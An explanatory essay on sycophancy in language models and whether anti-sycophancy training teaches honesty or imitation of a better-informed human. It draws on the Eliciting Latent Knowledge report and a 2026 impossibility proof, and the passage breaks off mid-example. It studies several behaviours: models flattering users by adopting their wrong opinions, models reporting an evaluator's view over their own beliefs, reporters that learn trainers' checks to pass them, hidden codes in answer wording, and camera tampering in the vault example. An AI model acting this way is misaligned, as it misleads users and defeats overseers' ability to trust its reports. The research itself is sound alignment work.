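# Anti-Sycophancy Fine-Tuning: Truthful Reporting or Simulation of a Better-Informed Human

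## Sycophancy and the two things a fix could teach

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to give the answer a user seems to hold or want instead of the answer it gives when the user states no opinion. The user's stated opinion is the cue, and the model's answer to the same question without it is the uncued answer. In a typical case from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the model apologised and named India.

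Developers can reduce this behaviour by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more selected set of examples. A model that no longer follows the cue may have learned to say what it takes to be true, or it may have learned to say what a more careful and better-informed person than the user would say. The two produce the same answers to most questions, so a method that teaches imitation can easily be mistaken for one that teaches honesty.

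### Why training can reward agreement

Developers usually build an assistant in stages. In pre-training, a network learns to predict the next word or piece of a word across a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it then learns from curated pairs of prompts and responses. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a second network, the preference model, learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce responses that the preference model scores highly. The labeller is the person or program whose judgement supplies the training target or the reward.

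Labellers mildly prefer responses that agree with the user. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses from a public set of human comparisons and had GPT-4 describe each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the human choice from those features. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as well as a large preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Labellers also favoured more truthful responses.

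Training can still amplify a small bias in the labels. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Let A be 1 if a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it does not, let r be the learned reward, and let β measure how strongly training optimizes for reward. For small β, training changes the rate of endorsement by roughly β · Cov(A, r), where the covariance is taken over the responses the model produces before this stage. If p is the share of those responses that endorse the belief, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward between endorsing and correcting responses. So endorsement grows if endorsing responses earn higher reward on average, but hardly changes if the model was already nearly certain to correct the user.

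Preference training is probably not where most of the habit starts, though. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open model families whose developers had published a checkpoint from every training stage. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models had reached at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training, on each of three benchmarks. The preference stage raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that dropping an answer when the user objects in conversation appeared mainly after pre-training. But every pre-trained model it tested already leaned towards claims in the prompt, and leaned further towards a professor's claim than an unreliable person's.

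A network trained only to predict text already gives some people's word more weight than others', before any labeller has rewarded it for doing so. A sensible reasoner would also give more weight to a professor, so this ranking of sources doesn't prove imitation. But it does mean that the model has some of what it would need to answer as an expert would, if training pushed it that way.

### The usual test, and what it finds

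Researchers normally measure sycophancy by asking each question twice, once with the user's opinion and once without, and counting how often the answer moves towards the opinion. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives an example in which the open model Qwen3.6-27B judges a forum post whose author leaves no tip when collecting food. In 14 of 15 samples across three neutral phrasings, the model judged that the author was not in the wrong. With the sentence "I think the author is in the wrong" added, it judged the author to be in the wrong in 4 of 5 samples.

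In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven models of about seven billion parameters each on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test covering 57 academic subjects. Before each question they inserted a line such as "I believe the right answer is B", always naming a wrong option. The models picked the user's wrong option 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% by model. Random guessing among four options would pick it 25% of the time.

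These figures count agreement, so they include questions on which a model would have chosen that wrong option anyway. Three of the seven models (OPT, Pythia and Falcon) are older and have no chat training, and all seven are far smaller than the systems most people use. Wang and colleagues also concluded that a user's claimed expertise hardly matters. When users stated their expertise in the first person, agreement differed by less than five points between beginner, intermediate and advanced users for six of the models, and by about seven points for Pythia. But when the prompt attributed the opinion to a third party, the four instruction-tuned models agreed with an expert 6 to 11 points more often than with a beginner, which fits what Yao and colleagues found.

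A model that changes its answer to match a user's opinion is not always flattering the user. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a prompt with an opinion in it can contain evidence, which makes changing the answer a rational update. A model that keeps its answer can still be influenced by the user. Yao and colleagues measured how far a suggestion shifts the model's odds between its own answer and the suggested one, separately from its own answer's initial lead. The answer flips only if the shift is at least as large as the lead, so a model can flip less after training because it has become more certain, even though the user's claim shifts its odds as much as before.

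### One patient, four models

The following case is invented, including the illness and the trials. A patient is taking antibiotic tablets for an infection. On the third day the fever goes, and the patient writes to a chatbot, "I feel fine, so I think I can stop taking these now." This is wrong, because the infection comes back in many people who stop so early. Most careful doctors would say to take the tablets for fourteen days, as their textbooks taught them, but the textbooks are out of date. Several large trials found that seven days cures just as many people with fewer side effects. The model's training text included those trials, and the evidence it has supports seven days.

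Four different models could be answering this patient. The first agrees with the patient that stopping is fine. The second answers fourteen days, because a careful doctor would say that. The third is a truthful reporter, meaning a model that answers with what it takes to be true, and it answers seven days. The fourth has learned to contradict users by reflex, so it rejects whatever the patient proposes.

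The model that says fourteen is a human simulator, because it answers with what some human would believe, given what that human knows and can see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report about getting AI systems to reveal what they know and people cannot see, introduced the term "human simulator". It calls a model that reports truthfully, giving the answer the human *should* believe, the direct translator. The model that follows the patient is also a human simulator, a crude one whose imagined human is the patient. A fix may have replaced the patient with a doctor, which would make the model a better-informed human simulator, whose imagined human is more careful or more expert than the user.

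The table shows how each model would answer three versions of the question, assuming that the two faulty models, the follower and the contradictor, both say seven days if the patient offers no view.

| Model | No opinion stated | "I think I can stop now" | "I think seven days is enough" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the user | Seven days | Stop now | Seven days |
| Simulates a careful doctor | Fourteen days | Fourteen days | Fourteen days |
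| Truthful reporter | Seven days | Seven days | Seven days |
| Disagrees by reflex | Seven days | No, seven days | No, fourteen days |

The usual test compares answers along a row. It detects the follower because the wrong opinion changes its answer. It detects the contradictor only if some of the opinions are right, since a model that always disagrees does very well when every opinion is wrong. Sharma and colleagues included both correct and incorrect suggestions in their question-answering test, and this precaution matters in training too. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes an anti-sycophancy training set that pairs prompts stating a wrong opinion with prompts stating a right one, to keep the model from learning to always disagree.

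Anti-sycophancy training can produce reflexive disagreement. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) used 1,000 questions that models had got wrong and had a simulated user offer the correct answer, adding "I am not sure". Models trained by supervised fine-tuning on anti-sycophancy data accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tested several training methods and several methods applied only while the model is running. It reports that making models less likely to yield to unsupported pressure often also made them less willing to change an answer on real evidence.

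The doctor simulator and the truthful reporter each give one answer across the whole row, so both score zero for sycophancy. Adding more opinions, stronger opinions or opinions from professors would not separate them as long as neither changes its answer, because the test only compares each model's answers with one another. One could instead grade the answers against a key, but the result would then depend on who wrote the key. If careful doctors wrote it, the simulator would get full marks and the truthful reporter would fail.

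Asking the model whether it is honest does not help. In an imaginary exchange in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a questioner asks a model whether it is now completely honest. The model answers yes because it predicts that the questioner believes it is.

### True answers and honest answers

A truthful reporter can be wrong. Suppose the trials behind the seven-day answer were badly run and fourteen days was the right course. The truthful reporter would still say seven. Its answer would be honest, because it matches what the model believes, but it would be false. The simulator would say fourteen, which would be true but not honest, because the evidence it had absorbed pointed to seven.

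Several papers distinguish honesty from accuracy. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines dishonesty as stating something the system believes to be false, and incompetence as stating a falsehood that it believes to be true. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define an honest system as one that accurately reports its beliefs about the world. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, compared models' statements under pressure to lie with their answers to neutral questions. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with training compute (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60).

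All of this depends on having some way to tell what a model believes, and the Singapore document concedes that honesty has no working definition without one. Ren and colleagues take a model's belief to be the answer it gives when nobody is pressing it to lie, provided that it answers related questions consistently. That is a reasonable way to catch a model that changes its answer under pressure. It would not catch the doctor simulator, which says fourteen days both to a neutral question and under pressure. Its "belief" and its statement match, so the benchmark would record an honest answer. Sycophancy researchers make a similar assumption whenever they treat the uncued answer as the model's own view.

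High accuracy also doesn't show whether a model reports the truth or simulates a careful expert, because the expert is right on most questions. The two kinds of model give different answers only where the expert is wrong or cannot tell, and some of the expert's errors do far more damage in training than others.

A medically trained labeller will spot that the patient's plan to stop on the third day is a mistake. The labels train the model to avoid it, and the truthful reporter and the doctor simulator get the same reward for doing so. Suppose a second patient writes, "I think I should finish all fourteen days," and the doctor grading the responses shares this patient's mistaken belief. The simulator agrees with them and gains reward, while the truthful reporter contradicts them and loses it. The grader may even think the truthful reporter disagrees by reflex. The sycophancy test doesn't detect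 the simulator's error, because the simulator says fourteen days with or without the cue.

Training can remove errors that users make and labellers don't, but it can teach errors that both make. Christiano and colleagues explain this in terms of loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. When a labeller makes a mistake, a model that simulates the labeller gets a lower loss than one that reports the truth, and when the labels contain no mistakes, the two get the same loss. Shared errors are also hard to find, because the people who would normally write the answer key make them too. To catch the simulator, an experimenter needs a question whose answer comes from somewhere other than the labeller's opinion, such as a later trial, a direct measurement or a record the labeller never saw.

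## The argument that better labels only produce a better imitation of people

Christiano and colleagues concluded in their 2021 report that better labels alone cannot guarantee a truthful model, because the model may learn to imitate the better labellers. If doctors with outdated textbooks teach a model to say fourteen days, replacing them with doctors who have read the trials might only teach it to imitate the new doctors. The report's own example doesn't involve flattery. It describes an imaginary vault for a diamond, and the disputed fact is simply whether the diamond is in the room.

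### The vault and the reporter

The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and moving parts that can stop a thief. People can't work out how to operate all the parts, so an AI system chooses the actions. A network called the predictor takes the camera's video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video that would follow. People judge which predicted videos look good, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video scores well.

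Some actions lead to a video of a safe diamond because the diamond is safe. Others lead to the same video because a thief has put a screen in front of the camera or left a fake on the pedestal. The judges can't tell these apart, so nothing steers the search away from tampering. Yet the predictor could hardly have forecast what a tampered camera would show without working out, in some form, that tampering had occurred. This is latent knowledge, something the model has worked out that the people questioning it cannot see or check. More cameras would help, but *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* looks for a method that doesn't rely on them, because a capable enough system might find plans that fool every camera. Its owners would then have to keep adding sensors to guard against their own system.

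They prefer to question the predictor directly, so they add a reporter, a second output stage that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can only supply training answers for situations they understand, so during training a weak AI operates the vault, and any tampering with the sensors is clumsy enough for anyone to notice. They hope that a reporter trained on these easy cases will still answer honestly when a much stronger system does something nobody can follow.

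A chat assistant's developers are in a similar position, although the assistant has no separate reporter. Their labellers can judge only some of its answers, and the developers hope it will be as honest in the rest.

### Two reporters with the same score

To work out what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. In a Bayes net, each node stands for a fact, such as the voltage on a wire or whether the diamond is in the room, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Fixing the values of some nodes gives probabilities for all the others. The predictor fixes the first part of the video and the actions, then infers the rest, including the second part of the video. A person labelling the case sees both parts of the video and the actions, and infers the rest with their own net.

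The two nets needn't contain the same nodes. A person may have one node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor may have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator, which is the truthful reporter in this setting, finds the diamond among the predictor's nodes and picks the human description that fits. The human simulator uses only the video and the actions, which are what a person would see, then runs the person's inference on them and reports the conclusion. When a screen hides a theft, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is still there.

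*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, an online essay about the eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) report, treats the human simulator as one example of a wider fault, in which the reporter learns to reason about the question on its own instead of reading what the predictor worked out. Such a reporter can't answer questions harder than its own reasoning can handle. A chat model could have this fault even if it didn't seek the user's approval at all.

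Suppose a reporter's loss is the share of training questions on which its answer differs from the label. The simulator's loss is 0, and the translator's is ε, the share of questions on which the predictor's net and the labeller disagree. Nothing is hidden in the training questions, so if the labels are correct and the predictor understands these easy cases, both reporters answer correctly and ε is also 0. If the labeller makes predictable mistakes, ε rises above 0 and the simulator has the lower loss.

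When different reporters fit the training data equally well, which one emerges depends on training's inductive bias, meaning the kind of solution it tends to find. Christiano and colleagues thought it was not obvious which reporter this would be, and that the mere possibility of getting the simulator made the method unsafe to rely on.

### How many mistakes are too many

Developers can try to influence the choice by adding a penalty to the loss. Call the penalty R and its strength λ, so that training minimizes the loss plus λR. The translator then wins if

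ε < λ(R of the simulator − R of the translator).

The right-hand side is the margin of error for the labels. If λ = 0.1, the value in the report's sample code, and the simulator's penalty is 0.05 larger than the translator's, an invented figure, training would still favour the translator with mistakes on up to one question in 200. If the two penalties are equal, or the translator's is larger, even perfect labels won't make training favour the translator. The report therefore mostly assumes faultless labels and considers whether anything would favour the translator in that case. A method that favours the translator with faultless labels will also tolerate a few mistakes.

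Their appendix on data errors suggests several ways to keep mistakes within the margin. Trainers can penalize an answer only if a person is confident that another is better, so that borderline questions don't count against the translator. They can also train an AI critic to point out how a labeller might have gone wrong, and drop the question if the labeller is no longer sure. If a reporter needs only 10,000 examples, any error rate well below one in 10,000 will do, though the appendix warns that some ways of speeding up learning could favour the simulator. Trainers can also search for the few examples that influence the result unusually strongly and check those again. With a billion examples, they would need an error rate of about one in a billion, which the appendix says careful labellers might be able to reach.

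That may be possible for clear video of a diamond, but the preference data used to train chat assistants fall far short of it, given the lean towards agreement that Sharma and colleagues found. Random mistakes by labellers would matter less, because neither reporter can predict them. The lean towards agreement is predictable from the prompt, so a model can lower its loss by learning it.

### Three attempts at better labels

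Christiano and colleagues tested training methods with a game in which a builder proposes a method and a breaker looks for a plausible situation where it would produce a bad reporter. One such situation is enough to defeat the method. The breaker has to show that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it had the information to answer correctly.

The builder's first idea is to get labels from someone who already knows the answer. A trusted person operates the vault and tries to fool a second person who is watching. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person might think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses 9. The observer thinks of 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody touched the camera. The operator knows that someone did, and writes the label. A reporter that simulates the observer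 therefore gets the question wrong, while the translator gets it right.

But a person could still understand the operator's trick. The breaker can describe a reporter that simulates a tireless observer who checks all hundred weaknesses, or at least does the best inference it can in the human Bayes net. When this reporter misses a trick, the predictor has missed it too, so the translator also gets the question wrong and the data again fit both equally well. The reporter and the translator give different answers only later, when a stronger system uses a fact that the human net lacks altogether. In the paper's example, this fact is a property of transistors that can corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to people.

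The builder might then try to improve the human net. People could use AI assistants to read, run experiments and weigh arguments much faster, and the better-informed operator could stage subtler tricks. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* granted that the assistants would be honest and would work as well as possible. But it aimed for a method that adds little to the compute needed to train an ordinary system, and explaining something may take far more compute than predicting it. For example, training a model to explain why a protein folds as it does might take much more compute than training one only to predict the shape. With limited compute, people and their assistants may never catch up with the predictor. The reporter can then do its best inference in the best human-understandable Bayes net they were able to build.

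Instead of improving their Bayes net step by step, people could use a machine to search for a better one. Imitative generalization, a proposed method, looks for the change to the human Bayes net that would let people make the best predictions. People then adopt the change and use the new net to write labels. But the net that predicts best may have no node for "diamond" or "robber". Someone who adopted it could forecast the video and still be unable to answer whether the diamond was in the room. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things a person or model uses to describe the world.

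"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" doesn't treat the problem as hopeless. It imagines aliens who are simulating our universe and who hand us the code. Discovering the code's rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the code running in front of us, we might match it to familiar objects in a few years. If people could specify how they would recognize the right match, trainers might be able to turn that into a training signal. Nobody had such a specification, so trainers still had a net that predicts well and several reporters that all seem to fit it.

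### The same ladder for sycophancy

Developers who want to reduce sycophancy also tend to look for better labellers, and the invented illness shows how the errors change as the labels improve. Seven days of tablets is right for most patients, but suppose there are two exceptions. People over 75 need longer, but the trials left them out, and only a supplementary table mentions this. People who take a common heartburn drug also need longer. Nobody has noticed this, but the model has picked up the pattern from thousands of case reports in its training text.

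| Who writes the labels | Error the labels correct | Error the labels still contain |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary user | None | Stopping when the fever goes |
| A careful annotator | Stopping when the fever goes | Fourteen days for everybody |
| An expert with references | Fourteen days for everybody | Seven days for people over 75 |
| An expert with AI help | Seven days for people over 75 | Seven days for people on the heartburn drug |

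Each set of labels penalizes the error in its middle column and rewards the error in its right column. A model that imitates any labeller below the first row can score zero for sycophancy, but the remaining errors get harder to find. Any pharmacist could correct the ordinary user, but the heartburn problem exists only as a pattern the model has absorbed.

Patients do better with each row, so better labels are worth paying for even if the model is only imitating the labeller. But the improvement doesn't show whether the model would mention the heartburn drug.

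*ELK prize results* describes proposals submitted to a contest that the Alignment Research Center, which published the 2021 report, held in January and February 2022. Several entrants suggested training a model on a series of evaluators, H(1), H(2) and so on up to H(N), each more careful than the one before, in the hope that the model would continue the series to the truth. The judges objected that the model could instead learn H(M), an evaluator somewhat better than any in the training data but still fallible. If simulating H(M) is simpler and faster than translating, nothing in training would favor the translator.

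Trainers could tag each label with the number of the evaluator who gave it. Always answering as H(M) would then fail to reproduce the earlier evaluators' mistakes, so the model would have to learn how answers change with the number. But the easiest way to do that is probably to model the people and procedures behind the labels. A model that did this could behave badly when asked to answer as an evaluator with a number far higher than any real evaluator's.

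The judges also considered proposals to have AI assistants improve the labels. They replied that their term "human simulator" already means a model of the limit of this process, in which AI helps people train an AI that helps people train another. They conceded that such a simulator might be too slow or complex for training to find, or might answer every question correctly. But anyone relying on either possibility would need an argument for it, and the judges had not seen one.

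### Penalties that might favour the translator

With perfect labels, the data can't distinguish the simulator from the translator, so Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would be larger for the simulator. They wanted to base it on how a reporter works, apart from its answers.

One option is to penalize complexity, since a simulator has to contain a model of how people think, while a translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's terms to human ones. But the model of human thinking has a fixed size, and the mapping may grow with the predictor. If the predictor describes a room in terms of physical fields, the translator has to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules and solid objects, before it can count the people. With a large enough predictor, the simulator would be simpler than the translator, and the penalty would favor it.

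This penalty looks weaker still for language models. A language model learns to predict text that people wrote, so it already contains a good deal of information about how people think, which a simulator could reuse. The report's appendix on sharing between predictor and reporter calls some reuse almost inevitable if the two are trained together. The report sets this possibility aside because it treats stopping a reporter from building its own model of people as the harder problem. But such reuse suggests that a chat assistant may need very little extra machinery to imitate a doctor.

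Penalizing computation time looks more promising. A simulator has to carry out a person's inference to answer any question, while a translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out, and the time saved may grow as the predictor does. The penalty works only if the training questions make human inference slow. Some inference is infeasible, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, but the translator couldn't answer a question like that either. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* leaves open the possibility that a clever set of questions would be slow for the simulator and quick for the translator, and it treats this counterexample as much less discouraging than the earlier ones.

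Trainers could also penalize a reporter for relying on the predictor's later, or "downstream", results. Suppose a thief hides the theft behind a fake screen, and the screen later rips. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the theft will happen, but the simulator must wait for the whole video to find out whether a person would notice. The breaker responds with a thief who first tampers with the camera and then steals only if nobody will be able to tell. Right after the tampering, people are already certain to believe the diamond is safe, although the theft may or may not go ahead. A reporter that stops as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so would finish sooner than the translator.

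Trainers could also penalize the simulator for working with almost any predictor, which it can do because it needs only the videos. The translator is more specific. If it detects a diamond by checking whether nodes 38 and 187 are equal, it will give nonsense when attached to a predictor that uses those nodes for something else. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by storing a description of the right predictor and answering nonsense for all others. The description takes little space if the predictor is simple to describe, and even an enormous predictor can be simple to describe. For example, a simulation of every atom in a room has a vast number of nodes, but the same few laws govern all of them.

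The remaining proposal is to penalize answers that are inconsistent across many cases. Suppose a thief will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. On a typical input there is a 1% chance that the vault stops him and a 1% chance that it tampers with the camera so that all seems well. Some action sequences include a harmless-looking step, X, that helps tamper with the camera. The predictor's estimate of the chance of tampering after X is 49%. People can see X but don't understand it, so they still put the chance at 1%.

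After X, the predictor predicts that the diamond will look safe about half the time. When it does, the simulator answers as a person would, treating tampering and a real rescue as equally likely. Since either one would explain why the diamond looks safe, a person would have little reason to believe both. Over many cases with X, the simulator therefore reports a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance that the diamond is safe, but a chance of well under 1% that both are true. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide about 6% of the time. The translator reports 49% and 1%, with both true about 0.5% of the time, as expected of unrelated events. Trainers could penalize the simulator for reporting both together less often than it would if they were unrelated.

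The breaker can answer with a reporter that learns which checks the trainers apply and adjusts its answers to pass them. To do this, the reporter has to find where people's probabilities are wrong. Running the full predictor for this would be slow, but a much smaller model might find the same errors. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of a model twice the size of the human net, working alongside a predictor a trillion times that size. It describes this argument as far from conclusive and says some consistency check might still give the translator a large advantage.

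Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about combining methods. They thought that penalties on computation time and downstream results, together with consistency checks, might force even a bad reporter to contain a translator alongside shortcuts like the one in the careful thief's case. Trainers could then try to extract the translator and discard the shortcuts. Christiano and colleagues put the chance of improving the penalties enough to force the reporter to contain a translator at less than 50%.

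The approach that "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers most promising is also its vaguest. A translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's own picture of the world is consistent, whereas a simulator's are consistent because it searches for a consistent story. A training method that could distinguish these reasons might select the translator, but the paper has no definition of a "reason" that such a method could use. For anyone who has to act immediately, it recommends training many reporters with different data and penalties, and distrusting any plan that even one of them flags.

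### What the contest added

The contest drew 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. A proposal earned a prize if it seemed to overcome every counterexample published so far. The judges therefore had to find a new counterexample for each family of winning ideas, often by adding a pessimistic assumption. They were surprised by how many entrants had arrived at the same ideas as one another and as the Center.

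The largest group of prizewinners wanted to reward a reporter whose answers help a second AI, for instance to guess the predictor's internal state, because honest answers should carry a lot of useful information. But a reporter could also pass information in code through its choice of wording. If trainers strip out the wording and require consistent answers, the reporter could still hide the code in facts that people can't check, such as, in the judges' extreme example, what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

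Another prizewinning proposal relied on continuity. In a hypothetical series of ten attempted thefts, the thief raises the fake screen faster each time, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames of video. The translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". Trainers could penalize sudden switches between similar cases, but they would have to measure similarity by the predictor's internal state. If the predictor stores its picture of the world as sentences, adding the word "not" would reverse the facts while barely changing the state, so the translator's answers would switch suddenly too.

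A third group proposed growing the predictor in small steps and updating the reporter at each one. Translation may be the easiest solution for a very simple predictor, and each later step would need only a small correction. The judges connect this proposal to a common hope among machine learning researchers that a model trained to be honest early will stay honest as it becomes more capable. Their counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of representing the world, which at first contributes only slightly to its predictions. The translator would have to learn to translate all of the second representation at once, and adding a simulator for the new part may be easier.

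The result would translate some of what the predictor knows and imitate people on the rest. A chat model could similarly report what it has worked out about arithmetic but give the textbook answer about tablets, so evidence that it is honest about one subject wouldn't settle whether it is honest about another.

Several entrants also suggested training in simulated worlds, where the programmer knows the true state of everything and nobody has to judge a video. Training data from these worlds would distinguish a reporter that translates from one that imitates people. The judges doubted that anyone could build enough realistic simulations, and a reporter might translate inside the simulation and imitate people outside it.

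### A worst case and the ordinary case

The builder-and-breaker game rejects a method if it fails in any plausible situation, however unlikely, so the counterexamples show that training could produce a simulator, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues called it "prima facie plausible" that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer the hard ones honestly. The predictor has to understand the situation anyway, and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer. They also acknowledged that many people who are optimistic about AI safety expect this.

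Christiano put the chance that the problem has a worst-case solution at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. Later work has turned a version of the worry into a formal theorem, which has to state its assumptions more exactly than a counterexample does.

The paper is also limited to "narrow" questions, which have a clear answer that a person would accept on learning the facts. Examples are whether the diamond is in the room and whether seven days of tablets cures most patients. Much sycophancy concerns other kinds of questions, such as whether the user's poem is any good. The argument doesn't cover those, since it's unclear what the truthful reporter would say.

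Even on narrow questions, the model can't report what it hasn't worked out. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* doesn't formally define knowledge, but it lists signs of it, in particular that some feature of the model's computation should reliably track the fact and help the model achieve a lower loss. The SmartVault's predictor meets this test, because a predictor that ignored tampering would predict the wrong video.

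A language model is a less clear case, because it learns to predict what people write. Learning how long an infection really takes to clear would help it predict the results in case reports. To predict the advice in most leaflets and textbooks, it only needs to learn that doctors say fourteen days. A model trained mainly on such advice might never form its own view about the tablets, and then "fourteen days" would be an honest answer.

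## A proof that feedback on answers cannot guarantee honesty

Whether "fourteen days" is an honest answer depends on what the model believes, so a proof about honesty has to define belief first. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues represented an agent's beliefs as a diagram of causes and effects, and used it to turn the counterexamples of Christiano and colleagues into a theorem. They proved that developers who train a model by marking its answers may end up with a model that reports what its marker would think, even if they never make a marking mistake during training.

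### The weather reporter

The paper's running example is an AI system that receives reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. Someone may also ask whether the sun was shining, which the weather station does not record.

Friedl and colleagues draw this situation as a causal influence diagram. Everitt, Carey and colleagues used such diagrams in *Agent Incentives* to work out which parts of its environment an agent has a reason to respond to or control. The diagram is a Bayes net with two extra kinds of node. Circles stand for facts about the world, here the sunshine Y and the measurements M1, M2 and M3. The square D stands for the agent's decision, here its answer, and the diamond U stands for the reward. An arrow from a fact to the square means that the agent can see that fact when it answers. Arrows run from the sunshine to the measurements,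 which it affects, and from the measurements and the question to the answer. No arrow runs from the sunshine to the answer, because the agent can't see the sky, or to the reward, because the developers can't see it either.

A variable is observable for an agent if an arrow runs from it into the agent's decision, and latent if not. The same variable can be latent for one agent and observable for another. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred its position from irregularities in Uranus's orbit, but observable for Johann Galle when he saw it through a telescope in 1846. In eliciting latent knowledge, "latent" means latent for the people asking the questions. The AI system may see the variable directly, or it may be better at inferring it. For example, a drone and its operator can receive the same laser scans, but only the drone may be able to work out the shapes of nearby objects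 from them.

Conditions after training may differ from those in training. In the diagram, such a distributional shift replaces the probabilities of one or more variables. If the reports start coming from a hotter country, the temperature might average 20°C instead of 10°C. Here, an agent is a rule that supplies a policy, meaning a way of answering, for every shift. It is robustly capable if its policy for each shift earns the highest possible expected reward under that shift. Suppose the wind gauge jams at "no wind", the agent learns of this, and the developers mark its answers against another station's readings. A robustly capable agent stops repeating the gauge's reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements.

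A training strategy consists of a reward, a procedure for collecting data and an algorithm that trains a starting agent on the data. The reward can depend only on variables that the developers observe, so it can't depend directly on the sunshine.

### When correct feedback rewards honesty

Friedl and colleagues use one diagram for the world as it is and another for the world as the agent believes it to be. An answer about Y is truthful if it gives the actual value of Y. It is honest if it gives the value that is most probable under the agent's diagram, given what the agent observes. An agent that puts the chance of sunshine at 60% is honest if it says "sunny".

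An honest answer can be false because the speaker lacks information or has a wrong picture of the world. The paper illustrates both cases with football referees. One referee repeats a rare mistake by good linesmen because he lacks the information to do better. Another overrules a correct call because he wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes.

If the agent's observations always determine the value of Y, and the agent is capable enough, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. The proof relies on an earlier result by Richens and Everitt, who showed that an agent close to optimal under every shift must have learned a close approximation of the world's causal structure. Because the observations determine Y, an accurate causal diagram assigns its true value a probability of 1. Once the agent's errors are small enough, its own diagram assigns that value a probability above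 one half, so its best guess is right. The result holds for almost all diagrams in which the best way of answering changes with conditions and the answer affects the reward only directly.

Correct feedback makes honesty the best policy even for an agent that lacks information. If a referee earns a reward for each call that an infallible video review confirms, he does best by making the call he thinks most likely to be right. Random errors in the review needn't change this, because the call most likely to be right can still earn the most on average.

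Mistakes that the agent can predict do change the optimal policy. Friedl and colleagues say that an evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, on some question in training, the agent's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about the evaluator's verdict. Training rewards answers that match the verdict, so the optimal policy is to give the evaluator's answer. Every robustly capable agent then becomes what they call an evaluation simulator. This term is broader than "human simulator" because the evaluator could also be a program.

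### The theorem and its proof

The impossibility theorem covers the more favourable case, in which the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. It also assumes that the evaluator goes wrong under at least one shift outside training, and that the training strategy is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable on the training conditions. Indifferent means that, for all the developers know, the strategy may produce any of these agents, so it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof has five steps.

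1. Define two goals. An agent with the honest goal gets 1 point for giving the most probable value of Y and 0 for anything else. An agent with the matching goal gets 1 point for giving the evaluator's verdict and 0 for anything else.
2. In training the evaluator is always right, so the most probable verdict is always the most probable value of Y. The two goals therefore have the same optimal policies under every training condition.
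3. Construct an agent that has an accurate diagram of the world and pursues the matching goal under every condition, in training and outside it.
4. Under the training conditions this agent's policy is also optimal for the honest goal, so it scores as well as any agent can. An indifferent strategy may produce it.
5. Take a shift under which the evaluator gets some question wrong. The agent's diagram still makes the right value most probable, but the agent gives the evaluator's answer, because its goal is to match the evaluator. Its answer is dishonest.

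The constructed agent is as capable after the shift as before it. Friedl and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them for the wrong goal.

Feedback on behaviour can't rule this agent out. Each row of the training data records the condition, the policy, what the developers observed and the reward, and an honest agent could have produced exactly the same rows. More data from the same conditions would also fit both agents.

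### Two agents and a jammed gauge

Suppose that in the weather reporter example, 60 of every 100 days are sunny and 40 are overcast. The rain gauge is dry on every sunny day and wet on every overcast one. Temperature is a weaker clue, since 54 of the sunny days and 8 of the overcast days are warm. The evaluator looks only at the gauge and takes a dry one to mean sunshine.

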